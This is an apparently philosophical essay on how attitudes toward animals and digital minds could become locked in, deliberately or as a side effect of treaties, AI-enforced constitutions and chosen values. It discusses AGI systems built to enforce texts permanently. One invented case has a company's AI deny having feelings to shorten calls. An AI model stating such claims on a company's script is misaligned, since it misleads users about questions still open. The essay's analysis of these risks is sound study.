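# Deliberate and Incidental Lock-in of Attitudes toward Animals and Digital Minds

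## What deliberate and incidental lock-in are

Lock-in is an event that greatly reduces how many long-run outcomes are likely for some feature of the world. Writers on the long-term future mostly apply the term to values. They worry that the moral opinions of one period, including its mistakes, could govern the world for thousands or millions of years. Animals would be affected by this but have no say in it. The same may be true of digital minds, which are computer systems that may matter morally for their own sake, for example because they may have experiences.

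A society can lock in its treatment of animals or digital minds in two ways. Deliberate lock-in occurs when actors set out to make a value last and succeed. Incidental lock-in occurs when a value becomes fixed as a side effect of stabilizing something else, such as a peace treaty or the goals of a widely used AI system. The difference matters for subjects that voters and officials seldom think about, because inattention might make deliberate lock-in less likely but also allow incidental lock-in.

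### Defining lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (Forethought, 2023), gives the most careful definition of lock-in. It defines a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has a non-trivial probability afterwards.

Suppose farmed animals have four possible long-run fates, each with a 25 per cent chance: the end of farming, farming under strict welfare rules, farming roughly as it is now, and farming on a far larger scale. An event that raises the chance of farming roughly as it is now to 96 per cent locks in the treatment of farmed animals. An event that changes the four chances to 30, 25, 25 and 20 per cent does not. An event that rules out the end of farming but leaves the other three fates open is an intermediate case.

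Finnveden and colleagues define these probabilities as those an imaginary, hyper-informed observer would assign. This observer has watched millions of civilizations like ours and treats only effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather, as random. A lock-in can therefore happen without anyone noticing at the time, and one that happens as a side effect would often go unnoticed.

They single out one type, global value lock-in, in which powerful actors who might have adopted many different values all come to hold values from a much smaller subset, and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. This need not last forever. A few million years is enough if it substantially affects how valuable the future is. An attitude toward animals is narrower than a whole set of values, and it could be locked in on its own. If liberals, nationalists and theocrats were all still competing to shape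 the future, but none of them gave animals any weight, nearly every political question except the treatment of animals would remain open.

Other definitions are based on what people are able to do. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) describes key aspects of a civilization's future that are "almost impossible to change", and *Value lock-in*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, describes values that "can no longer be altered". *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, defines lock-in as a past choice that puts the alternatives out of reach. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this approach because it requires deciding who counts as having which options. For example, an AI judge built to dislike constitutional amendments could, in some sense, approve one. It is hard to say whether the judge has that option, but much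 easier to say that it almost certainly won't use it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of their own definition, which is that it treats a rash decision to freeze one person's current best guess the same as the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and remains willing to change its mind.

The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition of lock-in available but finds the term awkward because it suggests a state that a society cannot leave. In some of the cases that worry him most, people in power could change their minds but never do, and they keep shaping society in the same way indefinitely. Defining lock-in as a state that persists with high probability can include too much. *What is lock in*, a post setting out the working definition of the group Formation Research, takes this approach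 and acknowledges that the Great Wall of China then counts as a lock-in. But too strict a test of persistence leaves out a society confined to endless cycles of boom and bust. It also leaves out an event such as one country becoming the sole world power, which might shape everything that follows even if the form of government kept changing.

MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if it might easily not have occurred if history had gone differently, if it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and if it predictably changes the expected value of the future. On this view, lock-in as Finnveden and colleagues define it is a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp threshold. That seems right. A law that makes cage-free farming somewhat less likely over the next century and a treaty that permanently rules it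 out differ in degree, so we can learn something about the treaty from evidence about the law, though perhaps not much.

Past moral attitudes did not stay fixed for millions of years. These authors expect the future to differ mainly because of AGI, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a regime could rely on the permanent loyalty of AI supporters far more easily than on that of people.

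### Entrenchment, strategic and otherwise

Entrenchment is a milder concept than lock-in, and social scientists have studied it for longer. To entrench a rule or practice is to make it harder to change than it would otherwise be, though not necessarily permanent. In *Entrenchment*, the sociologist Starr (2019) traced this process through the inherited estates of European landowners, American slavery and the modern welfare state.

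Starr distinguishes planned from unplanned entrenchment. In an interview with the sociologist DiMaggio, in *Democracy's Long Game*, Starr calls the planned kind "strategic entrenchment" and describes it as "the pursuit of irreversibility". The standard example is writing a rule into a constitution. Other things last "because of the effects they generate", as when a pension programme creates millions of pensioners who vote to keep it. The management scholar Krammer, reviewing Starr's book, lists three mechanisms: strategic entrenchment, feedback loops that reinforce an existing arrangement (Starr's own, narrower use of "lock-in"), and cultural entrenchment, in which beliefs are bound up with social ties and institutions. The second and third can operate without anyone directing them. In a passage from the book that Wolfe quotes in *The Eternal Power Elite*, Starr compares many features of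 society to "the meandering streets of old cities", which people laid down for reasons no one remembers and which would cost too much to tear up.

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs 2015) makes a different distinction, between formal and functional entrenchment. Formal entrenchment works through the legal rules for making changes, as when a legislature requires a two-thirds vote for repeal or a party redraws electoral districts so that it cannot lose. Functional entrenchment achieves the same result through ordinary policy. It can strengthen a policy's supporters or weaken its opponents, change who belongs to the political community, or give the decision to a body that is responsive to one side. Franklin Roosevelt wanted to make Social Security, the American public pension, impossible to scrap, and he succeeded without any legal barrier to repeal.

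Lock-in is formal or functional depending on how it is entrenched, and strategic or unplanned depending on whether anyone intended it. Either means can occur with or without intent, so the text of a law is a poor guide to its purpose. For example, a constitution that nobody can amend may fix the status of animals without mentioning them. Someone may also introduce an ordinary farm subsidy in the hope of building an industry strong enough to defend itself permanently.

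An attitude can last without being entrenched in either way. Levinson and Sachs point out that laws against murder have lasted because nearly everyone still wants them, and they don't count this as entrenchment. Much of today's treatment of animals may persist for the same reason. But their definition takes people's preferences as given, however those came about, so it misses some cases of lock-in. MacAskill imagines a future in which people choose the preferences of the beings who come after them. If each generation designed the next to share its indifference to animals, majorities would always get what they wanted. Nothing would be entrenched by Levinson and Sachs's definition, even though the indifference would be very firmly locked in.

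### Aim and object

We can sort cases by asking two questions. Did the actor aim to make something last? And was the attitude toward non-humans what they wanted to last? If the actor had no interest in permanence, we can only ask whether their decision was about that attitude. The four examples below are invented.

| | The attitude toward non-humans was the actor's concern | The actor's concern was something else |
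|---|---|---|
| **The actor aimed at persistence** | The founders of a world government believe that only humans matter. They write this into its constitution and build AI judges to uphold it for good. | Two rival powers end a war with a treaty that AI systems will enforce permanently. The treaty protects all existing property. Livestock and software are property on the day of signing, and no negotiator gives either a thought. |
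| **The actor did not aim at persistence** | A ministry sets a provisional cage size for hens, to be reviewed in five years. Engineers train the AI systems that run the world's farms to that figure, each new generation of systems learns from the last, and the review never takes place. | A company wants shorter customer calls, so it has its AI deny having feelings whenever a caller asks. Competitors copy the script, later systems learn from the transcripts, and in time nobody treats the question as open. |

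Only the founders of the world government carry out a deliberate lock-in. The hen cages are a case of incidental lock-in. They are easy to misclassify because the ministry chose its policy on hens knowingly, but the policy became permanent through the way farms standardized their software, which the ministry did not intend. The treaty is perhaps the most troubling of the four cases, because the features that make it a good treaty, especially its durability, also make its omission of livestock last. A court or an AI system will fill that gap with a default rule, the rule that applies when a law, treaty or AI specification does not address a point. Here the default is that owners may do as they like with their property.

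Several writers on AI draw similar distinctions. *What is lock in* separates deliberate lock-ins from accidental ones, which emerge without human intention. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) discusses lock-in of a single AI model's character, which it calls "engineered" when designers consolidate a persona they chose and "spontaneous" when training leaves the model with preferences that no designer picked.

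Formal models suggest how a belief could become locked in without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a group of N agents, both people and AI systems, who learn partly from each other. Two numbers, λ₁ and λ₂, measure how much the humans and the AI trust one another, and the group's behaviour changes when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ passes 1. Simulated groups settled on the truth at 0.9, but all 15 groups simulated at 1.1 converged on a false belief, because each side took its own opinion, repeated back by the other, as new evidence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds a similar effect for a single user, who comes to trust a well-matched assistant, relies on it more, and ends up held to the preferences it learned at the start. These are stylized models, and neither is about animals. They make incidental lock-in a coherent possibility but don't show that it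 is likely.

### Effects that people foresee but do not want

One kind of case fits the table badly. Suppose that, before the two powers sign their treaty, an adviser warns the negotiators that the treaty will leave digital minds unprotected for as long as it lasts. The negotiators regret this but sign anyway, because reopening the text might restart the war.

Deliberate lock-in requires an aim, so this one is incidental. A rough test is how the actor would react on learning that the attitude would not last. The negotiators would be relieved or indifferent. A livestock industry delegate who had pressed for the property clause to keep animals out of the courts would think the plan had failed and want stronger wording. One treaty can therefore serve both kinds of actor. It makes sense to classify the lock-in by what caused it. If the treaty would have fixed the status of animals without the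 delegate's efforts, the lock-in is incidental, whatever the delegate hoped for.

Levinson and Sachs give a reason to doubt that the distinction between deliberate and incidental lock-in matters. If entrenchment is a problem because the past controls the present, the constraint is just as tight whether or not anyone intended it. They cite Medicare, the American health programme for older people, which seems as secure as Social Security although nothing suggests that its designers set out to make it so. They also cite Congress's casual decision in 1970 to exempt existing coal plants from strict pollution rules, which created an interest group that later obstructed climate policy.

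The objection is correct about the hens, since a cage is the same size whatever the ministry intended. But knowing the intention helps in working out what public attention would change. If nobody has noticed an effect, someone needs to point it out, but a warning alone achieves nothing if the negotiators have already noticed the effect and accepted it. Someone then has to put pressure on them. A deliberate lock-in also has a defender, who may respond to public attention by resisting change more firmly. However, motives are hard to establish from outside, and people who entrench something on purpose often have good reason to call it an oversight.

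### Digital minds

The term "digital mind" covers advanced AI systems and whole-brain emulations, detailed computer copies of particular human brains. No accepted theory of consciousness settles whether any such system has experiences, or could. Some philosophers hold that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever it runs on. Others tie consciousness to living bodies and doubt that software can have it. Even those who take the possibility seriously disagree about whether the conscious subject would be the stored model, one running copy of it, or the character it plays in a conversation. A society could therefore ignore beings that suffer, or give up human interests for machines that feel nothing. Early lock-in is dangerous in either case because it would fix the answer before the evidence is available.

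Digital minds differ from animals in ways that affect lock-in. Animal farming has old laws, large industries and organized critics, whereas there is little settled practice for treating digital minds, so the first rules may meet almost no resistance. The number of digital minds could also matter. MacAskill thinks the vast majority of beings people create after AGI will probably be AI, with preferences their makers choose. The AI systems that uphold a constitution could also be among the beings whose interests it leaves out.

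### Salience

Salience is how much attention voters and decision-makers give a question. It is separate from opinion, which is what they think about the question. A large majority might tell a pollster that hens should not live in cages but never consider hens when choosing a candidate. Salience is also separate from intensity, since a person can hold a fierce view on a subject they think about once a year. It is separate from moral importance as well. If digital minds can suffer and come to number in the billions, their treatment could be among the most important questions even if hardly anyone thinks about it.

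Salience also varies between groups. Voters may be unaware of a subject that the twelve people drafting a treaty know well, and those twelve may matter more for lock-in. Salience can also change quickly. A scandal or an unsettling conversation with a chatbot may put a subject in the news for a month, and an irreversible decision made that month would face a more attentive public than one made the next.

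### Two claims to test separately

There are two claims about how low salience affects lock-in. One is that it makes deliberate lock-in unlikely, and the other is that it makes incidental lock-in more likely. People who hold one often hold both, but either could be true without the other.

The claim about deliberate lock-in rests on motive, because making a value last takes money, political favours and bargaining power, and few people will use these on a subject they never think about. Starr's history lends the claim some support. In the interview with DiMaggio, Starr argues that the urge to entrench is often strongest in groups that have long held power or privilege and see a change coming that could end it. As long as few people challenge the way farms treat animals, farmers have little reason to seek permanent protection. The same argument implies that deliberate attempts should become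 more common as salience rises. The claim would fail if a few people cared a great deal while everyone else ignored the subject, since a small group can sometimes write a rule without anyone else noticing.

The claim about incidental lock-in is about oversight. An attitude freezes as a side effect only if something else, such as a world government or a set of AI goals, first becomes stable for a very long time and then carries a fixed attitude toward non-humans along with it. It helps to consider the probability of each step separately. The salience of animals has next to no influence on whether great powers sign a permanent peace, but it could affect whether anyone asks, before the signing, what the text implies for animals and digital minds and gets an amendment clause put in. So the claim depends on more than widespread neglect. Defaults must also be bad or rigid when nobody looks at them,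 and attention, where it does arrive, must improve them.

If both claims hold, low salience reduces the risk of deliberate lock-in but increases the risk of incidental lock-in, so the total risk could go up or down. A campaign that made the treatment of animals a leading political issue might prevent a treaty from locking in poor treatment by accident, but it might also give opponents a reason to write a treaty that does so on purpose.

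## The view that nobody will bother to lock these questions in

On this view, low salience makes deliberate lock-in unlikely because people work to make a value permanent only if they care about it and expect to have to defend it. Hardly anyone feels that way about the low standing of animals, and fewer still have a settled position on digital minds. Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, but we can piece it together from work on what it takes to maintain stable institutions, the history of entrenchment, and a recent debate about whether farming has an economic future.

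### Entrenching against rivals

A government that wants a rule to last has to pay for courts and inspectors, and call in favours it could have used for something else. In a treaty negotiation, a delegation that insists on a permanent clause about livestock will probably have to give way on borders or weapons. Finnveden and colleagues accept that stability may not be worth what it takes to achieve, even to people who want it. They think the difficulty of reaching agreement with other actors is a much larger obstacle than the economic cost.

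People do go to this trouble when they feel threatened. MacAskill expects those in power to try to control the long-term future once they can, because rulers have often tried to entrench their ideologies. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III waged the Albigensian Crusade against the Cathars, a dissident Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I executed Catholics and outlawed the Mass. MacAskill's twentieth-century cases are Hitler's purge of the Nazi party, Stalin's Great Terror, which killed around a million people, and the Khmer Rouge's abolition of religion in Cambodia.

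All of these were fights between human factions. The Cathar clergy refused to eat meat, but Innocent targeted them for heresy and would have treated meat-eating heretics no better. MacAskill's explanation of why rulers entrench themselves also depends on rivals. Other people want power, so whoever holds it has to fight to keep it. A liberal government fears a fascist takeover, and a fascist one fears communism or liberal democracy. Animals cannot seize power, and no head of government today worries about an animal rights party.

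The list is weaker evidence than it looks, though. MacAskill chose these cases to show how often rulers suppress competing ideologies, so all of them involve competing ideologies. A list drawn from the history of farm law would look different. The purges do show that people will go to enormous lengths to secure permanence when they see an organized opponent, but animals have seldom had organized defenders strong enough to frighten a state.

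The argument also holds only if people's indifference to animals isn't a matter of principle. Most people who eat chicken like the taste and don't think much beyond that. In March 2026, participants in the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* discussed the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". In the main thread, Tremlett's *AGI & Animals* (2026), a commenter called OscarD argued that more people value animal welfare for its own sake than value its opposite. If so, few people would want bad treatment to continue once they gained nothing from it.

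In that week's live discussion (Tremlett, *AGI & Animals Symposium*, 2026), Lee Wall found it hard to imagine anyone locking in a basic preference for slaughtered meat. Wall could more easily imagine people locking in the belief that humans take priority because they are cleverer, or that wild nature should be left as it is. This seems to me the right limit on the argument that nobody will bother. People who would never defend a battery cage may feel strongly that humans come first, and a constitution that enshrined human priority would settle much about how hens are treated.

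### A model of the decision

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates what the argument depends on. Suppose an actor benefits from the present attitude to animals and would lose an amount L if society reversed it. The actor puts the chance of reversal at p and could remove that chance by spending C. Entrenchment is worthwhile for the actor when p × L is greater than C. Let L be 100.

| Chance of reversal, as the actor sees it | Expected loss | If entrenchment costs 10 | If entrenchment costs 1 |
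|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | Does not entrench | Entrenches |
| 20% | 20 | Entrenches | Entrenches |

If locking a question in takes 10 units of resources, an actor who sees a 20 per cent risk will do it, but one who sees a 2 per cent risk won't. If AI enforcement reduces that to 1 unit, the actor who sees a 2 per cent risk will do it too.

Salience affects the formula only if it changes the threat that the actor perceives, the size of the loss, or the cost of protection. A successful campaign against cages might convince egg producers that the chance of a ban is 20 per cent rather than 2, which gives them a reason to seek protection they had not wanted before. The same campaign might also raise the cost of that protection, because legislators now have to answer for it. If the cost rises to 25, the producers hold back again. An obscure question is no safer than a famous one if the cost of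 protection is low, or if a few insiders see a threat that the public has missed.

The model leaves out the fact that entrenchment rarely removes the whole risk. If giving up 10 only halves a 20 per cent risk, the actor breaks even. The model also leaves out time, which matters more. A 2 per cent chance of reversal per decade adds up to about 87 per cent over a thousand years, so an actor who planned that far ahead would see a serious threat where a minister facing an election in three years sees none. Almost nobody plans over a thousand years at present, but MacAskill expects the technology that follows AGI to allow indefinite lifespans. Rulers could then want permanence out of self-interest, since they would still be alive to benefit from it.

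### What happens to the price

The weakest premise in the case for complacency is that making rules permanent will remain difficult. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and give it the goal of enforcing it. The AGI would have authority over the military and the police, whose own AI systems and robots would also have to obey the constitution. The power would store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check whether later versions had drifted. Building this system would be a huge undertaking, but once it existed, adding a clause about animals would require little more than writing it and giving the other parties whatever they wanted in exchange.

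Finnveden and colleagues make a similar point about fixed costs. A society might have to pay for central enforcement of international agreements, or rebuild its government so that inspectors could continuously vet the most important AI systems. After that, making the arrangement last many times longer might cost little more, though they allow that other factors could raise the extra cost. Leaders may want to make these initial changes early for reasons unconnected with values. If AGI greatly speeds up technological and political change, people could live through an alarming number of wars and power shifts in a single lifetime unless they make their institutions much more stable.

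A dominant government could achieve lasting stability in stages. It could secure a few decades of stability, use them to develop better methods, and then secure a few centuries. It could even postpone the decision about which values to preserve. This weakens the idea that deliberate lock-in requires a founder with a grand plan, since a government that at first wanted only to survive could develop the means of lock-in before it had any values it wanted to lock in.

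Wealth also makes attempts at lock-in more likely. Finnveden and colleagues expect that a society with AGI could be extremely rich, and most people get less out of each extra unit of wealth as they grow richer. Someone who already has every comfort gives up little by spending a tenth of their income on making their favourite institutions last. Other people have values without such diminishing returns, such as wanting as many happy beings as possible. If they also care about the distant future as much as the present, their main concern will be how civilization uses the resources of space, and stability will be essential to them.

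Getting other actors to agree would still be difficult. Finnveden and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that AGI could help with this too, since rivals who don't trust each other could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give those systems the power to enforce it.

Agreements that are easy to reach would also help anyone who wanted to lock in good treatment. In *Moral Trade*, Ord explains that people with different moral views can make deals that leave each side better off by its own standards. Suppose a clause protecting animals is worth 50 to one state and would cost an indifferent neighbour 1. Any payment between 1 and 50 would benefit both. If hardly anyone is committed to treating animals badly, any party that wants to protect them should be able to do so at little cost. But that party has to take part in the negotiations, and low salience makes that less likely.

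### If farming loses its economic purpose

A lower cost of entrenchment may not make it more likely, because the loss may fall as well. An actor entrenches when the risk p is greater than the cost C divided by the loss L. If C falls from 10 to 1 while L falls from 100 to 10, the risk must still exceed 10 per cent. The most popular reason for optimism about farmed animals amounts to a claim that L will collapse. Tractors replaced most plough horses, and nobody has since fought to keep horses in harness. Better food technology might make livestock unnecessary in the same way.

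Erich Grunewald gave a careful version of this argument in Tremlett's thread. Grunewald concedes that technology has so far been bad for farmed animals, because it has made meat much cheaper to produce and the animals' lives worse. But meat may have little room left to improve in taste, price and convenience, while the alternatives have a lot. Grunewald therefore expects a crossover point, after which people can act on animal-friendly values with little sacrifice. Grunewald compares this to the Industrial Revolution, which probably made many people worse off before it made them better off, in Grunewald's view. OscarD added that at technological maturity, when people have made all the major inventions, animals will not be the most efficient way to meet anyone's material needs.

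Michael Dickens argues in *The future will be weirder than that* (2026) that either AI progress slows down or superintelligence makes the world too strange for factory farming to persist. He reasons that a civilization able to build self-replicating space probes could easily grow meat for less than it costs to raise an animal. He also sees no mechanism that would preserve the political dynamics of 2026 after AGI. Lewis Bollard, who writes a newsletter on farm animal welfare, doubts in *What could AI mean for animals?* that anyone will export factory farms to space, because livestock would be a cumbersome source of food there and many of the colonists might be digital and not eat. But Bollard also notes that the world is already rich enough to end factory farming many times over and has chosen not to.

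The best reply to the economic argument is that AI would make ordinary meat cheap too. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, a post responding to this kind of optimism, argues that robots would build and run barns as well as cultivated-meat plants, which grow meat from animal cells. Better biology would help livestock breeders as much as cell engineers. The price of both products would then depend mainly on feedstock such as corn and soy. Cultivated beef might become cheaper than ordinary beef, since cattle use a lot of their feed for things other than growing meat. But shrimp need less than two kilograms of feed per kilogram of growth, so cultivated shrimp might never undercut them. If a year's supply cost $10 from animals and $10.25 from cells, a rich consumer would choose based on taste and tradition, not price.

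The post puts the chance that AI makes factory farms obsolete at 32 per cent, assuming that humans as we know them continue to exist. It multiplies an 80 per cent chance that someone develops cultivated meat by a 40 per cent chance that this, or another method without living animals, then takes over most production. In *Intergalactic Torture Chambers*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog starts from the same 80 per cent but gives replacement a 70 per cent chance, which makes 56 per cent, and puts the chance that factory farms eventually end by any route at about 60 per cent. Both writers make clear that these are guesses. Rethink Priorities' *AI and cultivated meat* (2026), by Moulange and McAuliffe, reports considerable disagreement about when, if ever, cultivated meat will displace conventional meat at scale.

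Bentham's Bulldog, following MacAskill, also objects that slavery was profitable and growing when Britain abolished it, and that compensating the owners took about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. If a profitable practice can end for moral reasons, an unprofitable one can presumably survive because people are attached to it. One commenter on *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* imagines people who stay attached to the image of happy animals in a pasture, whatever a superintelligent adviser tells them about cultivated meat. Meat would have become a matter of identity for them, and Innocent III and Elizabeth I were fighting over identities. So the end of farming as a business would remove the most common motive for entrenching it but might leave a more stubborn one. An interest can also persist after the work that created it has ended. Another commenter recalls that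 American ports have paid dock workers to do nothing after machines took over their jobs.

I still give the economic argument some weight for farmed animals, especially in the stranger futures that Dickens has in mind. It is much weaker elsewhere. Wild animals, which OscarD considers the main issue, have never depended on an industry's profits to exist, and people who want to preserve nature as it is may want that permanently. For digital minds, economics gives companies a reason to pursue lock-in, since these minds could become valuable workers in the same decades in which livestock stop being worth keeping. If granting rights to its AI workforce would cost a company 1,000 and entrenchment costs 10, entrenchment is worth buying whenever the risk of reform is above 1 per cent.

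### Why the reason for not bothering matters

An actor in the model may decline to lock in an attitude because the loss would be small or because the risk of losing it is small. In the first case, the attitude is open to change, since nobody will resist reformers much. In the second, it barely needs protection. An actor who sees a 2 per cent chance of reversal and decides that permanence isn't worth 10 also believes that the attitude has a 98 per cent chance of lasting anyway.

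Livestock producers would lose a great deal from abolition, but in most countries they have little reason to expect it. So if they don't seek permanent protection, that is poor evidence that the question is open. Finnveden and colleagues think the world's values might stabilize without much dedicated effort, for instance if people stopped dying of old age and there were no major inventions left to disrupt society. An attitude to animals could then last as long as any other, even if nobody had thought it worth defending.

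## The view that attitudes will freeze as a side effect

People who expect incidental lock-in start from the premise that societies may soon have strong reasons, unrelated to animals or digital minds, to make themselves far more stable. On this view, a government, a treaty or a population of AI systems becomes very hard to change and preserves whatever attitude to non-humans was common at the time, even if nobody defends or notices that attitude.

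### Safety and power

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, share Finnveden and colleagues' worry that AI could crowd many wars and power shifts into a single lifetime. If a country has had one such upheaval every fifty years, and AI made political events a hundred times faster, upheavals would come every six months, and a person would have to survive 160 of them to reach eighty. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security requires "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections".

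Guarantees against violence and expropriation affect non-humans because they have to specify who is protected from violence and what people can own. Negotiators in a hurry would probably copy both definitions from existing law, which treats animals and software as property.

Leaders would also want stability for their own sake. MacAskill thinks an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, could put bioweapons within many people's reach and produce new ideologies persuasive enough to overturn the political order. Leaders would then have a strong incentive to secure their power at least for a while, and short-term control can be a step toward much longer control. A government that suppressed persuasive new ideologies in general would also suppress a persuasive case against owning animals, even if no one in the government had heard of it.

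Finnveden and colleagues also point out that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly end up in one eventually. At one in a thousand per year, the chance is 63 per cent over a thousand years and more than 99.9 per cent over ten thousand. But a society that stabilized in the year 5000 would freeze the attitudes toward animals held then. Today's attitudes would be frozen only if stability came early, so the view depends heavily on AGI arriving soon.

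### Stability that nobody works for

Finnveden and colleagues name four conditions under which the world's values might stabilize by default. The first two are an end to major inventions and an end to death from old age. The third is that anyone could cheaply give an AI system any goal and rely on it to keep that goal. The fourth is that AI systems would be equally good at acquiring money, knowledge and power whatever their ultimate goals, so no set of values would spread just because its holders competed better. Finnveden and colleagues call the combination of all four "not very unlikely" but don't give a numerical probability.

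Each condition removes something that has changed values before. The invention of agriculture, for instance, brought larger groups together and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy. The evidence on ageing is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both concern rulers, so we can't infer much from them about how a whole population's view of animals would change.

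None of the four conditions stops people from changing their minds. Someone who lives for ten thousand years has plenty of time to come across a good argument about how to treat pigs. But MacAskill describes a technology that could prevent even this, by letting people precisely edit their own beliefs and preferences. A religious believer might choose unshakeable certainty, and a community might press its members to adopt a permanent abhorrence of views it finds unacceptable. The believer would also fix whatever their faith teaches about animals, though that was probably not their aim.

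### A constitution that AI systems enforce

In MacAskill's plan for a permanent constitution, an AGI enforces the text, and the government periodically reloads the AGI's original version to check for drift. MacAskill compares this reloading to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant. Military and police machines also watch for anyone building disloyal machines, and they defer to the AGI when the text is unclear.

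This step matters most for subjects that the text omits. Finnveden and colleagues describe how it might work in an unforeseen case. The institution starts a fully reset copy of the AI system, with its original values, and tells it only what it needs to know to judge the situation. The institution can also brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss the answer, which reduces the influence of any one briefing. Institutions could not do this with written texts alone. For example, nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a moral dilemma that a new technology creates, because they left too little behind.

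Human courts have often filled such gaps with the morals of their own day. In 1971 the US Supreme Court began using an amendment from 1868 to strike down laws that discriminated against women, which most of the amendment's drafters did not have in mind. An AI judge restored to its state at the founding would be much less likely to do this. If asked about the treatment of pigs, it would apply the standards of the founders, who ate them.

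Finnveden and colleagues imagine a very cautious institution that goes further, shielding its AI systems from questions its original values can't settle, or even halting any philosophy that might cause values to drift. Such an institution could stop people from developing better views on animals even if it had no position on animals itself. However, the AI could discuss difficult cases with the founders before they handed over power. A founder asked about pigs might well answer that later generations should decide, and the restored judge would then repeat that answer for as long as the constitution lasted.

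A single country could build such a system within its own borders, and rival countries could build one to enforce agreements between them, so no world government is required. Bostrom and Shulman call the enforcers of such agreements "treaty bots" and suggest that two states could trust one if they built it together, or if the less skilled state designed it and the more skilled one inspected it.

### A treaty against coups

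Suppose two states fear that a small group could seize power with an army of loyal machines. They sign a treaty that forbids anyone to use armed AI systems against a lawful government. The treaty also guarantees the life and liberty of all "human persons", and it protects property that people lawfully hold on the date of signing, because juntas reward their supporters with confiscated property. Jointly built AI systems will enforce the treaty permanently.

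Farm pigs are property on that date. Forty years later, one of the two parliaments bans pig farming, and a farmer complains that the ban takes away protected property. The enforcers must decide what the property clause covers. If it covers only the animals alive at signing, it stopped applying to pigs when the last of those animals died, perhaps twenty years after the treaty began, and the ban stands. If it covers every kind of thing people could own at signing, no parliament can abolish the ownership of pigs, though it might still regulate their pens. The negotiators were thinking about juntas and never considered which interpretation they intended.

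Wild boar belong to the same species, but in many legal systems they have no owner until someone catches or kills them. The property clause doesn't apply to them, and either parliament can protect, cull or vaccinate them as it likes.

An AI system that a company owned at signing is worse off than the pig. Software doesn't die, so even the narrow reading protects the company's ownership indefinitely. Even if researchers later find good evidence that the system suffers, nobody can free it without the owner's consent, because it isn't a human person. A digital copy of a human brain is harder to classify, because the enforcers would have to guess whether the negotiators would have called it human. MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), counts the treatment of such copies among the unresolved questions about digital rights.

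A treaty that omits a subject can still bind later decisions about it, either because another clause covers the subject or because the enforcers answer new questions as the founders would have. An omission leaves a question open when the treaty returns everything it doesn't mention to ordinary law and no other clause restricts it.

| | Unmentioned matters return to ordinary law | Enforcers decide as the founders would have |
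|---|---|---|
| **Farmed pig** | Open if the property clause covers only animals alive at signing | Closed if the founders took the ownership of pigs for granted |
| **Wild boar** | Open | Open to hunting and conservation rules, probably closed to legal rights |
| **AI system owned at signing** | Closed by the property clause | Closed |
| **Copy of a human brain made later** | Open | Depends on whom the founders would have called human |

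Adding a clause that nothing in the treaty limits laws on the treatment of animals or artificial minds would change most of the table. The signatories would give up almost nothing by making this exception for animals, but making it for digital minds would conflict with the treaty's purpose. Bostrom and Shulman warn that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either give up one person, one vote in its present form or regulate the creation of such minds. Negotiators who want to prevent anyone from taking power by mass-producing voters therefore have a good reason to reserve political rights for humans, and they might do so without any opinion on whether AI systems can suffer.

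### Successors and star systems

An attitude can also freeze without being written into law. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way and depends on new people growing up without too much pressure to agree with their elders. Once parents can choose their children's values and companies can choose their AI systems' values, society could lose that source of change even without a dictator.

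Suppose 20 per cent of people reject factory farming, and the figure rises by three percentage points each generation. Opponents become a majority after eleven generations. If parents instead use technology to choose children who share their moral outlook, the figure stays at 20 per cent. These parents may never have thought about farming and may only want children they will get along with. But many parents already try to raise children who are kinder than they are, and some would use the technology for that. Attitudes would freeze only if most parents who used it copied the prevailing outlook as a whole, which is the easiest choice for those with no particular view about one part of it.

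The allocation of star systems could have a similar effect. If defenders in space have a large and lasting advantage over attackers, whoever first receives a star system can keep it indefinitely. MacAskill notes that the allocation might follow a rule of finders keepers, an auction or a principled scheme, which could itself be misguided. The question could come up soon after an intelligence explosion, because sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond, would probably require only as much energy as the sun emits in minutes or hours.

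The people who choose the rule would probably be thinking about the balance of power between states. If they left animals and digital minds out of it, they would still be deciding whether owners may fill planets with wildlife or create minds that suffer terribly. MacAskill considers lock-in considerably more likely for space than for digital rights, and expects that officials may have only a few years between taking the subject seriously and acting on it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is not an encouraging precedent, since its repeated phrase "the Moon and other celestial bodies" suggests that its drafters gave little thought to the rest of the solar system.

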